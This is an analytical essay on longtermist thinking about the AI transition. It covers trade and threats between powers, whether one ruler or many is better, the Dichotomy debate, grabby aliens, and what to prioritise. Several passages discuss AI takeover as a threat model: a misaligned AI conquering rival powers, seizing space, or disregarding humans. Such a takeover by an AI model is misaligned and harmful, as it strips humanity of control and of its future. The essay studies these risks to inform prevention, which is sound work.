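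The number of centres of power therefore matters less than how many people share power within them. Four dictators who valued their private projects a thousand times as much as the shared good would have no reason to switch to funding it, because *n*/*r* would be only 0.004. Four democracies with billions of citizens could gain a great deal by switching, but their citizens might prefer to fund national projects. In Forethought's example, a world of 10 billion people includes a nation of a billion, whose members value a unit spent on the nation at 0.01 and a unit spent on consensium, the shared good, at 0.0001. If each member gives up one unit for the nation, it gets a billion units, worth 10 million to each member. If everyone in the world gives up one unit for consensium instead, the result is worth only a million to each member. The powers would probably need a treaty to fund anything that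 all humanity valued.

The main objection is that people may not respond to good bargains as the argument assumes. People who learn that some charities do far more good per pound than others rarely give a much larger share of their income. They may likewise set aside a fixed fraction for shared goods, even if those goods become a million times cheaper.

With other preferences, distributing power widely can reduce spending on shared goods. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and each person wants only 10 for private use but values those 10 a thousand times as much as the same amount spent on the shared good. A sole ruler would keep 10 units and spend the other 990 on the shared good. If a hundred people had 10 units each, they would spend everything on themselves. Cooperation wouldn't help, because *n*/*r* is only 0.1. These numbers are invented, but Forethought identifies preferences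 of this kind as an exception to its conclusion.

Shared goods may not be worth much either. People could agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or to leave most of space as an empty nature reserve.

### Threats between powers

Ord notes that moral trade could reward bad behaviour. Someone who cares nothing for animals might start eating meat so that others will pay him to stop. A power that doesn't care about animals could go further and threaten to torture vast numbers of them unless a power that does care hands over some of its stars. Both sides of a trade think the world is better for it, but the victim of a threat thinks the world would have been better if the other power had never existed, whether or not the victim gives in.

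Carrying out even a few threats could cancel the gains from trade. In Tomasik's example, compromise is worth 10 points to each side. If resources used to cause suffering do four times as much harm as the same resources could do good, threats that use 2.5 per cent of all resources would cancel that gain. If they do ten times as much, 1 per cent would be enough. People with better values who are unwilling to make threats could lose most of their territory even if no threat is carried out.

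Little research has been published on threats, partly because writing about them could encourage them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied the problem in depth. A law against threats would help, but they aren't sure that all the powers would accept one or that it would last. A power that expected to gain from threats would have a reason to refuse.

They work out what trade could achieve on different moral views, first if threats that are carried out use a small but meaningful share of resources, and then if nobody carries out any threats. A mostly-great future is one with more than half the value of the best feasible future.

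| Moral view | With some executed threats | With none |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above; goods and bads combined; bads not much weightier | Mostly-great future likely | Likely |
| Bounded above; goods and bads combined; bads much weightier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded above; goods and bads counted separately; similar limit on bads | Unlikely, with a total of zero at best | Likely |
| Bounded above; goods and bads counted separately; bads have no limit or a much larger one | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing | Likely |
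| Linear; bads not much weightier | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other people's values happen to fit well with it | Unlikely, with the same exception |
| Linear; bads much weightier | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The last column may overstate the prospects for views that count bad things separately. If one part in 10²² spoils the future, stopping threats isn't enough. People with such a view would also have to buy off every power that kept miserable digital servants or enjoyed cruelty for its own sake.

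MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survived, would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its potential. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent because of the possibility of trade and convergence, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent after closer study.

### One ruler or many

MacAskill and Moorhouse count concentrated power among the main obstacles to a good future, because the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them has the right values. If one person in a thousand has the right values and the powerful are a random sample, the chance that at least one of them does is 0.1 per cent with one ruler, 0.4 per cent with four, and 63 per cent with a thousand. Four dictatorships are therefore hardly better than one. As with shared goods, the number of people who hold power matters much more than the number of separate powers.

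Whether this diversity is worth anything depends on how value grows with resources. If value is linear and nobody trades, a guaranteed thousandth of the future is worth the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of having all of it. If value rises with the logarithm of 10²⁰ units of resources, the guaranteed thousandth is worth 85 per cent of the maximum, while the one-in-a-thousand chance is still worth only 0.1 per cent. With linear value, the case for spreading power has to rest on trade, and rivals who value resources linearly gain little from trade unless they share some goals.

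A surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a world dictator might bring about a very good future. Given enough time and superintelligent advice, he would work out what was truly valuable, come to care about it and pursue it successfully. No rivals would threaten him, and no majority could forbid something valuable that it disliked. If his private wants were modest, he might devote almost all his resources to what was valuable.

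But if reflection reliably led people to the truth, it would lead the rulers of four powers or a billion voters there too. They would then want the same things and have little reason to threaten one another. If reflection works for only some people, one ruler and four are again equally good prospects under linear value, before counting any trade or threats. So convergence alone gives no reason to prefer one ruler. One ruler would be better only if several powers would lose more to threats, competition and failed cooperation than they gained from trade.

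Forethought considers another reason a selfish ruler might put resources into shared goods. The universe may contain huge numbers of other decision-makers, far out of reach, who think much as he does. Under evidential decision theory, one theory of rational choice, he should treat his own decision as evidence of what they will decide. If he puts resources into consensium, they probably do too, and he values what they create. This could favour shared goods as strongly as an agreement among billions of people would, and he would have no way to free-ride. It would work only for a ruler who accepted the theory and believed that such counterparts existed.

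A world ruler would probably not be reflective either. Anyone who wins absolute power has probably wanted it very much. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is mistaken. A ruler could use superintelligent advisers the same way, and they would pursue his first ideas with great skill. If those ideas were wrong, he could use the methods Finnveden and colleagues describe to preserve them for millions of years, with no other power left to try something better.

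## How much a single AI transition decides

A few quantities determine how much depends on one AI transition. Let *m* be the probability that the transition produces a single power that lasts. If several powers last instead, let *d* be the share of the future that does well if the transition succeeds and goes to waste if it fails, and let *r* be the fraction of that difference that persists despite later competition. Suppose that value is linear, and that a single power would bring about the best feasible future after a success and a worthless one after a failure. As a fraction of the best feasible future, the stakes are then

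*m* + (1 − *m*) × *r* × *d*

With invented values of 0.2 for *d* and 0.5 for *r*, the stakes are 0.46 if *m* is 0.4 and 0.19 if *m* is 0.1. In the second case, the chance of a single power still contributes 0.10, more than half of the total. So someone who is 90 per cent sure that several powers will last may find that most of the stakes come from the chance that they are wrong.

If many AIs of similar power coexist, *d* may be small even for the leading developer. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that better systems would soon replace a flawed first one, and that developers could learn from its faults. Researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without having seen it or its precursors, but a few years of trial and error produced methods that worked fairly well. A single power would allow only one attempt. The essay adds that many AIs could restrain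 a misaligned one, much as societies restrain criminals, but only if attack is not much easier than defence.

The formula also uses the same *m* for success and failure, although a failed transition may be more likely to end with one power, because the misaligned AI conquers everyone else. Let *m*₁ be the chance of a single power after a success, *m*₀ the chance after a failure, and *v* the value of what the other powers hold. Using *m*₁ in the formula, the stakes then rise by

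(*m*₀ − *m*₁) × *v*

If *m*₁ is 0.1, *m*₀ is 0.4 and *v* is 0.5 (again, invented numbers), this adds 0.15 to the 0.19. Extinction needs a similar correction if a failure in one power could kill everyone in the others.

The stakes are higher still if the future could be worse than nothing. If a failed single power would create suffering half as bad as the best future is good, the first term becomes 1.5*m*, and the 0.46 becomes 0.66.

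If value levels off as resources grow, keeping some share of them matters more than the size of that share. Suppose value rises with the logarithm of resources, there are 10²⁰ units in total, and a transition decides how a fifth of them are used. If people with good values already control the other four-fifths, losing the fifth reduces value by half of 1 per cent of the maximum. If nobody else has good values, losing it reduces value by about 97 per cent of the maximum.

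### Four cases

The table applies the formula to four kinds of future, with *d* at 0.2 except in the last row. The numbers are illustrations.

| Case | *m* | *r* | *d* | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One power | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Several powers, with shares fixed by strong defence | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Several powers under open competition | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Several powers, with humans excluded whatever happens | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

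Open competition means having none of Assadi's safeguards, such as a world government or strong defence, so most of what one transition achieves fades. The exception is a failure that introduces values able to outgrow all others, which would bring *d*, *r* and the stakes close to 1.

The last row is zero only because humans lose their share either way. Much more depends on the transition if it decides whether humans have any AI allies. In the example from *The Polarity Problem*, a tenth of the AIs are aligned. If those AIs permanently held a tenth of the resources, and humans would otherwise have nothing, the AIs' alignment would be worth 0.1.

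The stakes are ten times higher when defence fixes the shares than under open competition. So the persistence of several powers lowers the stakes compared with a single winner, but makes whatever first divides resources between them more important. Suppose negotiators could transfer 5 per cent of all star systems from people who would waste them to people who would use them well. With fixed shares, the gain is 0.05 for as long as civilisation lasts, but if only a tenth of the transfer persists, the gain is 0.005. War, bankruptcy and revolution have undone many unfair divisions of land, but if nobody can take a star system by force, a bad first division may remain until the owners choose to change it.

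The division could also come before anyone has decided what the resources are for, since a group could claim a galaxy before settling its values. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes small spacecraft carrying an AGI and tiny robots. These would build an industrial base at their destination, then radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

### Whether the future is all or nothing

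The formula treats a single power's future as either the best feasible one or worthless. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi examine a broader version of this assumption, which they call Dichotomy. It holds that the difference our civilisation makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or very large, and that nothing we do can change this pattern. If so, the only way to improve the long-run future substantially is to make the good outcomes more likely, as Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, recommends.

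To test the rule, they split the effect of an action into two parts. Let *P*₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do nothing useful, and *K*₀ the expected value of the future if we avoid it. An action changes these to *P*₁ and *K*₁. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the action's effect on expected value is

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving the futures in which we avoid it. Under Dichotomy, the second term is always very small.

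Suppose terrorists could build a weapon capable of killing everyone, and a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to nothing. This government would also be somewhat authoritarian and make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. With *K*₀ set at 1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is −0.05, so the world government does more harm than good, even though Maxipok implies that it should be established.

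One argument for Dichotomy uses an analogy with a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough while those farther out escape. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would similarly approach the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could choose almost any future, and that people rich enough to satisfy their ordinary wants may still not spend the rest on doing good. Some people, for example, want to be richer than everybody else. Each would stop wanting more wealth once he was the richest, but if many people want this, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all.

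Another argument is that value has a low upper limit, so most civilisations that survive will come close to it. The limit would have to lie in a narrow range, low enough for most futures to approach but high enough that we have not already reached it. Badness probably has no similar limit. A future that filled ten solar systems with suffering seems far worse than one that filled a single solar system, perhaps ten times as bad. If the best future is no better than a pleasant society in one solar system, while cruelty could fill 10²² star systems, even a tiny chance of the worst outcome would make human survival bad on average. One reader doubted that there would be many lives not worth living, because beings with such lives would end them if they could, except where someone created suffering to carry out a threat.

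The remaining argument is that the best use of resources may produce over a thousand times as much value as nearly any other likely use. In a survey that MacAskill and Assadi cite, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasant feelings behave similarly. MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by a neutral life for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten years presumably does not think the best possible experience is a thousand times better. However, we did not evolve to be happy, and much better experiences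 than ours may be possible. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

Even if the best uses are that much better, futures of intermediate value are still possible when several groups divide the resources, as in the valorium example. Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. If we give some weight to theories on which value varies continuously, our expectations will include many futures of intermediate value. MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that the all-or-nothing theories might involve much more value and so dominate the average. But they point out that, by this reasoning, we would give even more weight to ever more extreme theories, until the expected value had no finite limit.

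A reader defended a weaker version of Dichotomy. It says that *most* events that could permanently move us away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10 per cent of the value we could otherwise have had, and so would be existential catastrophes. This allows for exceptions, such as an equal split between a good civilisation and a useless one. The same reader objected that a rule of thumb cannot be false. It should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might adopt, and the paper does not show that its alternative would do better. This criticism seems fair, because the world government example proves that Maxipok can fail but not that it often does.

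Another reader argued that dividing resources among very many groups could support Dichotomy. Suppose each group independently has a 50 per cent chance of using its share well. With four equal groups, the total value could easily be a quarter or three-quarters of the maximum. With a million, it would almost certainly be within a fraction of 1 per cent of a half. All the surviving futures would then be worth about the same, so the main thing would be to survive until the division. The argument holds for efforts to improve a single group, which would barely change the total, but anything that made every group more likely to use its share well, such as better rules for dividing space, would still raise it.

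### How much this century may settle

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely the possible futures differ in value. Suppose the future is now equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. If the variance fell by a third, someone who knew everything that had happened by 2100 might put the chance that the future is worth 1 at about 79 or 21 per cent instead of 50.

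He attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction and AI disempowering humanity. Those two dangers would therefore account for less than a sixth of today's variance. Much of the rest comes from ways people could make their values last, such as institutions run by loyal AI. People might also learn to edit their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, could make himself so certain of his faith that no later evidence would change his mind.

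In the example with values of 0 and 1, a transition with stakes *S* that is equally likely to go well or badly accounts for a fraction *S*² of the variance. Stakes of 0.46 account for 21 per cent of it, and stakes of 0.19 for less than 4 per cent. The stakes would have to be 0.58 to account for a third. MacAskill's figure is a personal judgement, not derived from a model, but it shows that someone can think this century extremely important and still expect most of what matters to be undecided in 2100.

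### Who would come after us

MacAskill argues that other civilisations might replace ours if humans went extinct. He is replying to people who doubt that anyone can steer the far future but often make an exception for extinction, because they expect an empty universe to stay empty. If humans die out but most other mammals survive, he thinks there is a more than 50 per cent chance that another species will build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth will remain habitable. If no such species evolves, or if all life on Earth dies, he gives about a 50 per cent chance that aliens will eventually settle our part of the universe.

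If both chances are 50 per cent, the probability that nobody replaces us is 25 per cent. Preventing extinction would then be worth 75 per cent less than it first appears, provided the replacements would do as well with the universe as we would. MacAskill gives the same reduction as an example. Anyone who thinks human values are unusually good should apply a smaller reduction.

AI takeover is different because the AI would probably build its own civilisation. Someone who believes only that any civilisation is better than none therefore has no obvious reason to think that preventing takeover would improve the long-run future, unless they also believe that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill doubts that people who are willing to make this judgement can consistently refuse to ask whether the long-run future would be better under American or Chinese dominance. In both cases,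 an event this century changes who shapes civilisation, and the effect may be permanent.

If the AI's values are worthless, takeover could be much worse than extinction, because the AI would occupy space that others might have used well. Suppose a human future is worth 0.5 on average, any replacement would be worth the same, and the chance of a replacement after extinction is 75 per cent. Extinction then reduces the expected value of the future by 0.125. An AI that fills our part of the universe with paperclips and keeps everyone else out reduces it by the full 0.5.

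### Alien powers and the limit on Earth's share

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), which MacAskill cites, offers some support for the idea that aliens would replace us. It models "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent new civilisations like ours from appearing there.

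The model begins with the puzzle of why humans have appeared so early. Suppose that intelligent life requires *n* hard steps, each usually taking much longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some stars will burn for trillions of years, so nearly all intelligent life should appear around them in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of it should come after us, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no suitable planet lasts longer than 50 billion years. They explain our early arrival by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, after which no species can evolve in unoccupied space as we did.

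"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates the number of hard steps from the timing of major events in Earth's history. It estimates how often grabby civilisations arise by treating our own date as typical of when they begin. It infers how fast they expand from our seeing none in the sky. If they expanded slowly, many of their regions should look enormous to us. If they expand at close to the speed of light, most of those near enough for us to see would already have reached us.

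On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation stops expanding where it meets a neighbour.

This would limit what any transition on Earth can decide. MacAskill gives 20 billion as the number of galaxies that people could still affect. A civilisation that held 100,000 to 30 million of them would have between 0.0005 and 0.15 per cent of the total. Even a perfect singleton on Earth would be one power among many, and a misaligned AI from Earth would ruin only the region it reached before its neighbours did. The formula for the stakes would give the same fraction as before, but of a much smaller total.

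Under a limit of this kind, we would seem to lose little by delaying. If the nearest neighbour is 200 million years away, setting out a century later would reduce our eventual territory by roughly a millionth. Even a slightly better chance that the transition goes well would be worth that loss, though this comparison leaves out rivals on Earth, who might not wait.

The estimates depend heavily on the theory of hard steps, which other scientists have challenged. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) uses a simpler model without hard steps. Its only inputs are the rate at which expanding civilisations or machines appear, the speed at which they spread, and the earliest time they could appear. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, a rate of about one per million galaxies would fill half of the universe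 by today. If they spread at close to the speed of light, one per billion galaxies would be enough.

In this model, the fraction of galaxies that remain untouched is *e*^(−*X*), where *X* is proportional to the rate. If a given rate leaves the universe half full, a rate ten times higher would leave only 0.1 per cent of galaxies untouched, and a rate ten times lower would leave 93 per cent. Only a narrow range of rates therefore produces the roughly half-full universe that Hanson and colleagues estimate. If the true rate is much lower, our neighbours may be very far away, and Earth's transition could decide the use of far more than 30 million galaxies.

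### Three scenarios about agreement

If several powers would all come to want what is truly good, it matters little which of them controls the stars. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three scenarios, assuming good conditions for moral reflection. In the first, hardly anyone with different preferences comes to agree. In the second, humans generally agree with one another but not with AIs or aliens. In the third, a fairly high fraction of humans, AIs and aliens come to hold the right values and act on them.

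If hardly anyone will ever agree with you, the obvious strategy is to seek power yourself. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone with a billionth of the world's power, who expects the future to be a hundred-millionth as good as it would be if she controlled everything. She might increase her power a hundredfold over a lifetime of successful effort, which would improve the future by about a millionth of its value under her full control.

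Suppose that agreement will be broad, that civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and that the future will reach 10 per cent of its potential if it does. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 would add a millionth of the possible value (0.00001 × 0.1). Raising the fraction of its potential that a surviving civilisation reaches by one part in a million would add almost as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that someone who devoted her life to either task could achieve more than this. They conclude that we should usually act as though broad agreement is possible, because most of us can achieve more if it is. MacAskill adds that he would care less about what happened to the distant universe if there were no truth for everyone to find.

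The argument works for people with very little power. A government or AI company that already had 1 per cent of the world's power and could double its share would gain 0.01 in the scenario without agreement, 10,000 times the individual's gain in the example. So the actors best placed to seize power have the weakest reason to accept the argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse make an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously, but that covers the cases that matter most in an AI transition.

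How bad an AI takeover would be also depends on the scenario. If people don't agree on what is good, a future controlled by misaligned AI is nearly worthless by your standards, but so is one controlled by most other people. If agreement is broad, an AI that took over might discover what is good and pursue it. The difference in value between human and AI control is largest if humans agree only with each other, the scenario that MacAskill and Moorhouse find hardest to believe. Even so, misaligned AI might be less likely than people to reflect in the right way, and it might kill everyone alive today.

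### Descendants who do not share our values

Robin Hanson goes further in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, arguing that our descendants were never going to share our values, with or without AI. Human cultures are very flexible and have changed enormously over the past 100,000 years, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change. He expects those rates to increase more than 50-fold in the next century or so, so people alive today might live alongside descendants with very different values and much more power.

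Hanson sees three main differences between a future of competing descendants and one in which a single AI rapidly improves itself and takes over. In the takeover, the AI comes from engineering instead of sex and parenting, which he doubts can matter so much. The change also happens faster, which he finds implausible. Finally, a single AI is less likely than a world of competing descendants to respect the property of obsolete humans. With competing descendants, older minds might retire and live off their investments, though Hanson warns that this is far from certain if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's pace.

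If Hanson is right, the stakes of aligning AI are lower than they seem, because the alternative to AI with strange values is people with strange values. One of his readers objected that he had overlooked an important difference, which is that all humans might die. Hanson's text suggests a reply, which is to ask how sure we are that human descendants are far less likely than AI to kill earlier generations, even when values change very fast. But this hardly shows that the risks are equal. Whatever their culture, people inherit bodies and brains that incline them towards friendship, play and care for children, and an AI need not have any of these inclinations.

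Hanson and MacAskill also disagree about whether past change is a guide to the future. Hanson extrapolates from past cultural change and expects change to accelerate. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot. If AI lets people make their values permanent, a period of very fast change could come just before values stop changing. Hanson's and MacAskill's views are compatible up to that point. Fast cultural change during the transition would make it harder to predict which values become permanent, but would not make the outcome less important.

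### What to work on

Someone who thinks a single power is likely, and that human control would be much better than AI control, has good reason to prioritise preventing AI takeover. Speed and safety then conflict sharply. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, a developer that expects the winner to take everything will try to solve alignment while racing, and give up only as much safety as it must to win. If several powers will last, a developer that finishes a few months late may lose only some market share, so everyone has more room to be careful. Expecting a lasting balance of power could therefore reduce the danger, because developers would take fewer risks than if they expected a single winner.

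MacAskill and Assadi's reasoning implies that someone who thinks only extinction has lasting effects should not give priority to preventing AI takeover. Few people who worry about AI would accept this, which suggests that most of them already believe something other than extinction can have lasting effects.

Preventing concentrated power matters most if AI obeys its owners but the owners cannot be trusted. MacAskill thinks people likely to become world dictators are unusually prone to sadism, narcissism and psychopathy, and so more likely than an average person to do terrible things with absolute power. But preventing concentrated power can conflict with preventing AI takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging all AI projects under one government would raise the chance of alignment from 70 to 80 per cent, but also raise the chance of a lasting single power from 10 to 40 per cent.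 Suppose also that a multipolar future is worth 0.6 if this transition goes well and 0.5 if it goes badly, while a single power is worth *a* if its AI is aligned and nothing if it is misaligned. The expected value is then 0.513 + 0.07*a* without the merger and 0.348 + 0.32*a* with it, so the merger is worthwhile only if *a* is greater than 0.66. Someone who expects a single human ruler to waste most of the universe should oppose the merger, even though it makes alignment more likely.

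Hanson would put less effort into controlling values. He worries that people will vote to stop any strange future they see clearly, until progress ends. He thinks it might make more sense to strengthen the laws and property rights that would let older minds retire safely.

If defence is strong enough to make the first allocation of resources permanent, shaping that allocation becomes the priority. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and treaties on space and digital minds that expire unless governments renew them. They want altruists to tackle "grand challenges", defined as events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. With *m* at 0.4 and *r* at 0.5, an agreement that improved the use of 1 per cent of a multipolar future would add 0.3 per cent.

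Such an agreement may be hard to reach. One reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to destroy the world, but will find it much harder to agree on which values or procedures should become permanent. Waiting would give them time to reflect, but MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people could also demand more in a later bargain. Today, many people would be satisfied with a long, comfortable life and a modest share of what AI produces. Once they have that, they may want galaxies. Governments could partly avoid this problem by guaranteeing everyone a good life now and leaving the distant stars unclaimed until later.
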